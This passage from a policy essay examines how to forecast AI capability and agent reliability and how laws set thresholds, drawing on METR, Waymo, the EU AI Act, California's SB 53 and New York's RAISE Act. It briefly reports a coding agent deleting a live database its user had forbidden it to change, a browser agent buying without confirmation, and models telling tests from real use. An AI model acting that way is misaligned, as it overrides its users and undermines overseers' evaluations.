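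He doesn't think METR can estimate 99% horizons with its present methods. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole suite had 228. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if even 2% were broken, every model's estimated 99% horizon could be zero. The 3.5-minute figure therefore illustrates how quickly the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises, but it isn't suitable as a safety limit.

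### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

Researchers can also measure reliability directly, by giving an agent the same task several times and changing the conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time.

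The combined score covered consistency from one attempt to the next, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Over the two years, it rose only a little, although accuracy rose a lot. The score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models were noticeably better at estimating their overall chance of success, and they broke the airline's rules less often. But they were still inconsistent, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many agents handled a broken tool well but did worse when someone rephrased the request.

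The small gain doesn't mean that agents fail as often as they did in 2024, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. An agent that goes from always failing to succeeding four times in five drops from 1 to 0.36, though any customer would prefer the newer version. The study does show that higher accuracy hasn't made agents nearly as predictable as one might expect, at least on two benchmarks and with one set of supporting software for each.

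Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were because the answer key marked some correct work as wrong.

Answer keys can also pass work that nobody should use. A program that checks whether a customer received the right refund may not check whether the agent exposed another customer's data in the process. Rabanser and colleagues cite three cases in which a system that its makers considered capable failed in use. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had forbidden such changes. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without asking for confirmation, and a New York City chatbot advised businesses to break the law. These cases show that such failures happen, but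 we can't estimate how often without a count of the uses that went well.

The same failure rate can be tolerable in one job and unacceptable in another. Many programmers have adopted unreliable coding assistants because they can read the code before running it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant but should not be left to work alone. For the grid regulator, the operator's role therefore matters as much as the model's score.

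### Proving that failures are rare

A test record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a system fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A system with a 1% failure rate therefore has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials. So after 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. More generally, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when n times p is roughly 3. This is known as the rule of three, and it matches Kwa's estimate of 300 tasks for a 99% horizon.

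Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to safety*. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show they were no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the same formula would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

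The test can be harder than this. If the cars are really 20% safer than people, and the developer wants an 80% chance of proving that they are safer at all, Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars. The required mileage also depends on the human death rate, which had fallen by more than a third since 1994.

Common harms are much easier to test for. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match them. The hundred cars could drive that far in two months. The distance needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so testing is least informative about the disasters people most want to rule out.

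America's Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving that from experience alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore supplement test flights by analysing how each component can fail and building in backups. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, argues against Kalra and Paddock that nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the miles driven add to the confidence engineers already had. It concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence. Engineers have less to start from with a language model, because they can't yet list the ways it might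 fail as they can for a valve or a relay.

California's rules for driverless vehicles require both road testing and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that makers of light vehicles must submit this safety case and complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one. Even if a car drove 50,000 miles without a crash, its true rate could be as high as 60 crashes per million miles, about 30 times the rate that human drivers report. The test miles can reveal that a car drives badly, but regulators have to rely mostly on the safety case to judge whether it is safe.

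### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has since driven enough on public roads to test some of these claims. Its own figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and researchers can check them against crash reports filed with the federal government. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a smaller gap from an independent study of about 50 million miles.

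A gap of that size in injuries can't plausibly be due to chance. Deaths are harder to judge. Waymo has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries. The miles were also driven over several years, during which the company expanded into new areas, so both the car and the driving it had to do changed.

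The 82% reduction is an average over very different conditions. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because people crash much more often in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A motorist filmed another Waymo on Interstate 280 trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and saying that Waymo's earlier corrections hadn't stopped its cars from entering work zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways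 amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must now show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California once before that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

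Few regulators have had such good data on exposure. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 150 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it published its crash rates city by city. But its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, and Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for only a year. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it would leave out the work-zone incidents, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries. A car that enters closed lanes endangers road workers even if it hits none of them, so the department was right to treat the incidents as evidence.

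It is less clear whether the ban makes the roads safer. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than people on freeways, replacing them with human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. A comparison that leaves out freeways can't show whether the cars are safer there. The restriction is at least narrow, since it applies only to the roads where the failure occurred, and the department can lift it once Waymo has fixed the problem. To impose it, the department needed only prompt reports of incidents and the power to act on them, not a forecast.

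### Forecasting failures that testing misses

A developer can't rule out rare dangerous answers by testing a chatbot before release. By the statistical rule of three, if none of 1,000 test requests produces a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 0.3%. Popular models handle billions of requests a day, and at that rate every billion requests would produce three million dangerous answers.

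A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the hundredth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each request's probability of succeeding, even when that is tiny, which gives more information per test than recording only whether the request worked. The paper then examines how the highest probability in a set of requests rises as the set gets larger.

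In a made-up example, the most dangerous of 100 requests a developer tests works one time in a million (10^−6), and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in a thousand (10^−3). The tenfold increase halves the exponent. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, so the most dangerous of 10,000 requests should work about 3% of the time (10^−1.5). If users send 100,000 requests, the developer can expect the most dangerous to work about 18% of the time (10^−0.75), even though no request in its tests worked more than one time in a thousand.

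The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time over a wider range of tests. The method underestimated the danger in about a third of cases, compared with almost three-quarters for a simpler statistical method. Although a factor of ten is a wide margin, the forecast is still far more useful than a report of no failures.

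Requests that rarely get a dangerous answer can also pose a risk when many people send them. If 100,000 people each send a request with a one in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one person gets one is about 63%. A developer who looked only for requests that usually work would miss this risk.

The method fits its line to the ten most dangerous requests in the test, so it depends on a few extreme results. Jones and colleagues checked it on sets up to a thousand times as large as the test, but a billion requests is a million times as large as a test of 1,000. They also assumed that requests after release would be of the same kind as those in the test, but attackers look for new kinds of request when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Waymo's cars had a similar difficulty when they moved from city streets to freeways. Bengio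 and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so even the same request may get a different answer after release.

### What a model adds to misuse

A dangerous answer does little harm if the person asking could easily have found it in a library. The relevant measure for misuse is marginal risk, which is the chance of harm with the model minus the chance without it.

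A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure part of this. In Active Site's laboratory trial, about four of the novices who had AI models completed the tasks, compared with about five of those who had only the internet. Because so few succeeded, the 95% range for the difference is wide, from about ten percentage points worse for the AI group to about seven points better. The trial rules out the large benefit that most forecasters expected from those models, but not a doubling of the novices' success rate. It also can't show how much newer models would help novices, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

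A model's marginal risk depends on what "without the model" means. If each of five successive models makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but after the fifth, success is about two and a half times as likely as it was before the first. Competition creates a similar problem. If three developers have equally capable models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because an attacker would use one of the other two. A regulator who assessed the models separately would therefore find almost no marginal risk in any of them. She would do better to compare current risk with the risk at a fixed earlier date, or with the risk in a world where none of the three models existed.

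### From a score to a probability of harm

No trial can measure the last steps towards a real attack, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI reached that level years before most participants expected. Even with AI at that level, the estimate fell back to 0.4% if governments required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and developers protected their models better against misuse.

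If those medians are accurate, the capability raises the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying that by at least 100,000 deaths gives an expected loss of at least 1,200 lives a year, which a government could compare with the cost of screening DNA orders. This calculation links a measured capability to a harm, as premise 3 requires, but each step rests on an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
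|---|---|
| From a test score to a capability | The testers got the best out of the model, and it behaves the same way outside the test |
| From a capability to help for an attacker | Answering questions about laboratory work carries over to doing it, and the attacker can follow the advice |
| From help to attempts | The experts know roughly how many people want to do this and what stops them |
| From attempts to successful attacks | Safeguards and defences stay as they are |
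| From a successful attack to damage | Past epidemics or attacks are a fair guide to new ones |

In biology, researchers have tested the second step more directly than any other, and Active Site's trial gives reason to doubt it. Models could answer a virologist's questions well, but they didn't yet measurably help novices in the lab. The experts in the study gave their estimates before the trial, so some might now give a figure lower than 1.5%. Others might give a higher one because the models have improved so much since.

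Twenty years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, because the chance of such a period is 94% at the lower figure and 74% at the higher. By the rule of three, it would take about 200 years without one to rule out the higher figure with 95% confidence. The estimates may still be the best available, but a government that uses them is relying on expert judgement it has almost no way to check.

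Models of cyber risk include more of the steps from capability to risk. In late 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published nine such models, each for a different kind of attack. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A computer then combined the estimates many times, each time drawing a new value for every estimate from its range of uncertainty.

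Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly loss is $50 million. A better model then raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 6%. No factor rises by more than half, but the loss more than doubles, to $108 million. If defenders also use the model to fix their software, and the success rate falls to 3% instead, the loss is $54 million, close to the original $50 million. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so regulators can't distinguish between them using its benchmark score.

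Errors in the factors multiply too. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about four. If the errors share a cause, such as experts overrating what a benchmark score means for real attacks, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16. Dividing the problem into more steps makes the reasoning easier to criticise but doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate.

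The cyber models are easier to check than the biosecurity estimates because criminals attack computer networks every day. Insurers and governments could compare a model's predictions with actual losses within a year or two and correct the factors that were wrong. Victims would need to report attacks much more consistently and, when they can tell, say whether the attackers used AI.

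## Thresholds and triggers in law

To comply with a rule, a company needs to know which systems the rule covers, when it starts and what the company must then do. It can't get this from an estimate of how often agents will cause blackouts. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether legislators can write thresholds and triggers that companies can follow, inspectors can check and courts will uphold.

### Four things a threshold can measure

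| Threshold | What it measures | How easy it is to check | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An input to capability | Fairly easy, from chips, electricity use and the developer's records | Badly, as training runs grow and methods improve |
| Demonstrated capability | What a model can do on a test | Harder, because the result depends on the testers' effort | The level stays relevant, but the test may saturate |
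| Speed of progress | How fast capability is improving | Hardest, because much of the evidence is inside companies | Fairly well, if the scale is stable |
| Observed harm | What has already gone wrong | Easy for crashes, harder for crime or bias | Very well |

Existing laws on frontier models mostly base their thresholds on training compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. But two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

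A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger. A law could apply to any model that matches expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, regardless of how the developer trained it. But a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason not to elicit its model's best performance during testing.

Crossing a threshold on the speed of AI progress is a sign that forecasts based on the old rate are too slow, so regulators have less time than they planned for. It doesn't mean that any particular model is dangerous. Anthropic has adopted such a threshold for itself, but none of the laws described below contains one.

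Observed harm is the most familiar basis for regulation, and California's vehicle department relied on something close to it when it barred Waymo from freeways. Rules made on this basis come too late to protect the first victims, which matters most if the first accident could be very large.

Legislators can combine these measures, for example by using compute to choose which models to test and the test results to decide which duties apply. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They recommend that lawmakers provide a way to replace a threshold's metric and change its numerical value.

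### When to act on a forecast

How early a regulator must respond to a forecast depends on her lead time. She should act once

T − m ≤ L

where T is the forecast time until AI reaches the threshold, m is a margin for error and L is the lead time. If the threshold is ten months away, the margin is three months and the safeguard takes six months to put in place, she can wait one more month.

If the threshold is a time horizon of one work-month (167 hours) and horizons double every 131 days, agents would reach it in September 2027, based on METR's January 2026 figures. A company might need four months to install a safeguard, such as closer monitoring of what its agents do. A statute can have a longer lead time. For example, the European Union's rules on the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act apply 40 months after the Act's entry into force.

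The margin should cover a plausible error in the trend. If horizons double every 89 days instead of every 131, the true wait could be as short as 68% (89/131) of the forecast wait, T. A regulator who wants to be ready even in that case should act once T falls to about 1.47 times her lead time, L.

| | Company safeguard | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 4 months | 40 months |
| Margin for error | 2 months | 19 months |
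| Forecast wait at which to act | 6 months | 59 months |
| Date to act, for a crossing in September 2027 | March 2027 | October 2022 |
| Agents' time horizon at that point on the trend | 65 hours | 46 seconds |

The company can wait until agents are less than one and a half doublings from the threshold. Legislators would have had to act more than two years before METR published its chart and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when systems could manage less than a minute of work. They would have had to foresee that systems would manage month-long tasks. Even without a margin, they would have had to act in May 2024.

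Lead times need a margin too, because they are also forecasts. The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, 24 months after the Act entered into force. The method above gives a margin of 11 months for a 24-month lead time, but the European Union postponed them by 16 months. At 131 days per doubling, horizons grow about thirteenfold in 16 months. The European Union also postponed the rules for AI built into products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

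The European Commission proposed that the duties begin once the technical standards were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and they would probably find a date tied to a capability forecast even harder to plan around than one tied to the standards.

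A statute is too slow to respond to a particular capability forecast, but it can set up an agency and give it powers that take effect within months. The EU has partly done this for the most capable models.

### Compute and forecasts in European law

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, official online text) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The presumption is a rough prediction of capability from compute, and a developer can challenge it. To do so, the developer has to show, from what the model can do, that it doesn't present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

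The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. A small model that millions of people use to run software could therefore come under the stricter rules.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act already relies on a modest forecast. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. The rule is easy to apply because the developer is predicting its own training run, which it has planned and paid for.

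Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or chips have become more efficient. It does so by delegated act, which becomes law unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Horizons that double every 131 days would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 in that time, and a regulator could allow for that growth. But "state of the art" more naturally means existing technology than technology that forecasters expect. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure of 10^25.

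The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes much further in using projections. Outside experts wrote it to help developers comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Developers must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

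Other parts of the Code also require developers to look ahead:

- When they review their safety framework, they must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.
- In their report on each model, they must describe how they plan to develop it over the next six months and how later versions may differ.
- When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for improvements after testing, for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.
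- If a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon, they must take measures to keep it acceptable before they proceed.

The last duty resembles the timing rule but gives no numbers. Suppose a developer needs four months to install a safeguard and expects to reach the next tier in four to ten months. The Code doesn't define "soon" or specify whether the developer should plan for the early date or the late one. A cautious developer would start work today, while another could plausibly argue that it can wait six months.

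CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. A developer can comply with the Act in other ways. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office unredacted, but the Code has no procedure for scoring the estimates afterwards. A company could predict that a tier was two years away, reach it in six months, and only have to update its framework. If the AI Office kept the estimates and compared them with what happened, it would gradually build the record of tested forecasts that regulators now lack. METR (2025) includes such estimates in a template framework for developers, so the practice may spread beyond the signatories.

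### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that extra duties apply to those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The revenue test measures a company's resources rather than its model's capability, so a small company with an unusually capable model would have only the lighter duties.

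The larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law sets no particular standard for the plan and only requires companies to explain whether and how they handle such risks. A poorly placed threshold therefore does less harm than it would in a stricter law, because it affects only whether a company has to publish documents.

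SB 53 requires no forecasts from developers, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The legislature must then pass any change, which could easily take another year. An earlier version would also have required the attorney general to report on dangerous models from smaller developers, although covering them would still have taken new legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, describes leaving such changes to the legislature as slower but more democratic than the EU's power to designate a model.

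New York's RAISE Act originally used its own test, combining 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version adopted California's definition of covered models instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. Such an office can usually make changes faster than a legislature, within the statute's limits. If the two states later update their laws separately, developers may lose the common definition.

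### How a compute threshold ages

In 2023 the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the largest runs reached 10^26 operations in 2025 and kept growing fivefold a year, they would use more than 10^28 in 2028, over a thousand times the threshold.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such fixed thresholds would cover. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of a detailed estimate of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of the compute to train models for release, and that this share would be divided between large and small models as it was in 2017–2023.

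In April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and two with more than 10^26, the threshold that California and New York use. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 will exceed 10^26 (45 to 148). The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year, so an agency that hired enough staff for the first year would soon fall behind.

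These counts are not forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. They include some models that will never be sold in Europe or America, and perhaps some that generate only images or video. But they miss some smaller models, because the database contains only notable ones, and they leave out companies that modify someone else's model.

Outsiders have trouble counting even today's models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Kumar and Manning counted more a year earlier, also using Epoch AI's estimates. The two counts probably used different lists, and developers often don't publish their training compute, so it is too early to tell whether the 2028 forecast is on course. An agency that could demand the figures from developers could judge this much better.

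Better algorithms, however, reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 will take 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below both thresholds. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many ordinary models while missing a dangerous one. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

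The remedy depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to watch the most advanced models for unfamiliar dangers, they can define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run each year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer may not know how much compute its rivals have used. A competitor's much larger training run could also put a model below the threshold, even though that model is as dangerous as before.

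A relative threshold makes little sense for a known danger, such as help with biological weapons. The compute threshold would have to fall every year as methods improved, and would eventually cover university projects. A capability test is better suited, with compute used only to decide which models to test first.

### Computing at the time of use

Developers and customers can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, or have it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a computer network on each attempt, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The real gain would usually be smaller, because agents tend to repeat their successes and failures on the same task. But a hacker can easily tell which attempt worked, so even a modest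 gain is useful.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing compute thresholds don't count compute used after training. He considers the thresholds useful for a first screening of models but not sufficient for regulating them. Counting the extra compute would be difficult because someone other than the developer may pay for it. If a customer bought a thousand times as much next month, a model that was below a threshold at release would then be above it.

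In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) made a related criticism of the AI Act when several developers were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs. He argued that if progress came from sources other than larger runs, more companies would reach the frontier and regulators would find it harder to know which ones to watch. Training compute has kept growing since then, so this hasn't fully happened. He also expected the 10^25 presumption to be the cutoff in practice, because the Commission can't test every general-purpose model. That is still a good reason to keep the figure under review.

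The Code of Practice partly fills the gap. It lists compute at the time of use as something that can prompt a developer to run extra tests. It also asks signatories to consider the software and computing resources that people are likely to combine with the model.

### Use inside the developer

Many legal duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, but the developer may use the model internally long before then. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how European and American rules treat this internal use. Models used inside a company often have fewer safeguards and more access than the public versions. They may be able to read private code, change experimental software or start new training runs.

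The AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. An agent that helps to design the next model may or may not qualify for that exception. Under the Code, developers must provide a detailed report when they put a model on the market, but the main document covering internal models is the more general safety framework.

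California and New York both address internal use directly and require summaries of its risks every quarter. Kwon and Casper found that the laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and that neither state has an independent way to check the summaries. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system to outsiders.

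The delay between internal use and public release affects forecasts as well as enforcement. If developers use their best models internally for six months before release, a regulator who measures only public models is six months behind. If time horizons double every 131 days, the internal models' horizons would be about 2.6 times as long as those she can measure. She should move her forecast dates six months earlier, but she can't know the actual delay unless companies report it.

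### Approving changes in advance

American medical-device law lets regulators prepare for future capability without predicting when it will arrive. Since December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, their risks, and the tests each new version must pass. If a later version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

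A company that sells software for detecting strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it every six months with images from more hospitals. The company could agree with the FDA to release a new version only if it found at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans not used to train it. If the company wanted the software to also detect tumours, the FDA would have to review that change.

This shortens the lead time instead of improving the forecast, because the agency decides before the new version exists. The grid regulator could similarly decide now which tests an agent must pass before operators can stop confirming each of its switching actions. Operators could then benefit sooner if agents improved faster than expected, and the human checks would stay in place if the agents improved slowly.

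The method works well for devices because the manufacturer controls the changes and the device has a narrow purpose. The manufacturer also gains by passing the tests, so it has a reason to produce good evidence. A developer that crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities takes on new duties, so it has the opposite incentive. No one could list in advance all the new things a general-purpose model might learn to do.

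### How American courts review predictions

A company could challenge a rule based on a forecast by arguing that the forecast is speculative, but American courts have often let agencies rely on predictions. In the leading case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. This was a prediction, because nobody had yet built a permanent store.

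The Court upheld the rule without dissent, noting that the commission had considered the uncertainty openly and was using the assumption for a limited purpose. The justices held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise and at the frontiers of science. The commission therefore won because its reasoning was adequate, not because it had a record of accurate forecasts. Its prediction remains untested more than forty years later, because the United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from its power stations.

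An agency must still examine the relevant data and explain how the facts rationally support its decision. The Court applied this rule in the same month in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, when it rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had concluded that many people would detach the automatic belts, but it hadn't seriously considered requiring airbags alone.

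An agency that projected METR's trend would need to justify starting the line in 2023 instead of 2019, and to respond to evidence that progress in real work is slower. It would also have to explain why a software time horizon is relevant to the use it wants to regulate, and that explanation would be the easiest to attack. A company could fit a different curve, but it wouldn't win merely by showing that its forecast was also reasonable.

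This deference covers an agency's predictions, but judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, as the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If Congress gave an agency power over models that "pose" a serious risk, a court might read this to exclude models that are only expected to pose one next year. Legislators who want an agency to act on forecasts should therefore say so in the statute.

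Legislatures themselves have more freedom. Courts generally uphold ordinary economic legislation if they can conceive of any rational basis for it, so a state doesn't have to prove that 10^26 operations is the right figure. The 2024 research finding of "no solid evidence" for such thresholds is a good scientific objection, but it would probably not be enough for a court to strike one down.

### Federal review before release

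The federal government has no general statute on frontier models, and its current arrangements make little use of projections. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities, and the White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework, in which companies give the government early access to their models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the government gets this access up to 30 days before release.

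Thirty days is enough to test a finished model, but the company in the earlier example needed four months for its safeguard. The government could ask for a delay, but the access period alone wouldn't give it enough time to prepare hospitals or power companies for a new kind of attack. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies can't forecast when they will cross a threshold that hasn't been published.

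The government has also used a much stronger power, export control. On 12 June it issued a directive that barred people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Lawfare reports that Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, and describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice. Export-control law exempts most such decisions from the ordinary court review that applied in *Baltimore Gas*, so an official could act on a weak forecast without having to defend it to a judge.

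Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

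A trend line would rarely meet that standard, because it describes models in general and the government would have to prove something about a specific model. Much would depend on whether judges required the harm itself to be imminent or only the danger of it. A model that matched expert virologists might create the danger as soon as its developer released it, but a major epidemic in any given year would still be unlikely, according to the expert estimates described earlier.

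A requirement that danger be imminent is easier to defend for a ban on release than for other measures. A court order can take effect within days, so the government can wait until the danger is close, and the requirement protects companies from being shut down on a guess. But an order comes too late once a developer has published its model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. Slower safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing the software in power stations, have to begin long before a judge would call the danger imminent.

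## A threshold on the speed of progress: Anthropic and METR in 2026

Anthropic has written a threshold for the speed of AI progress into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which safeguards it will adopt as its models improve. The threshold covers "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". If models help build better models, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and a safeguard that takes four months to install could come too late.

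On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Five days earlier, METR had published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. This is the clearest case so far of a developer basing a safety threshold on a trend in capability and not just on its level.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth of effective compute.

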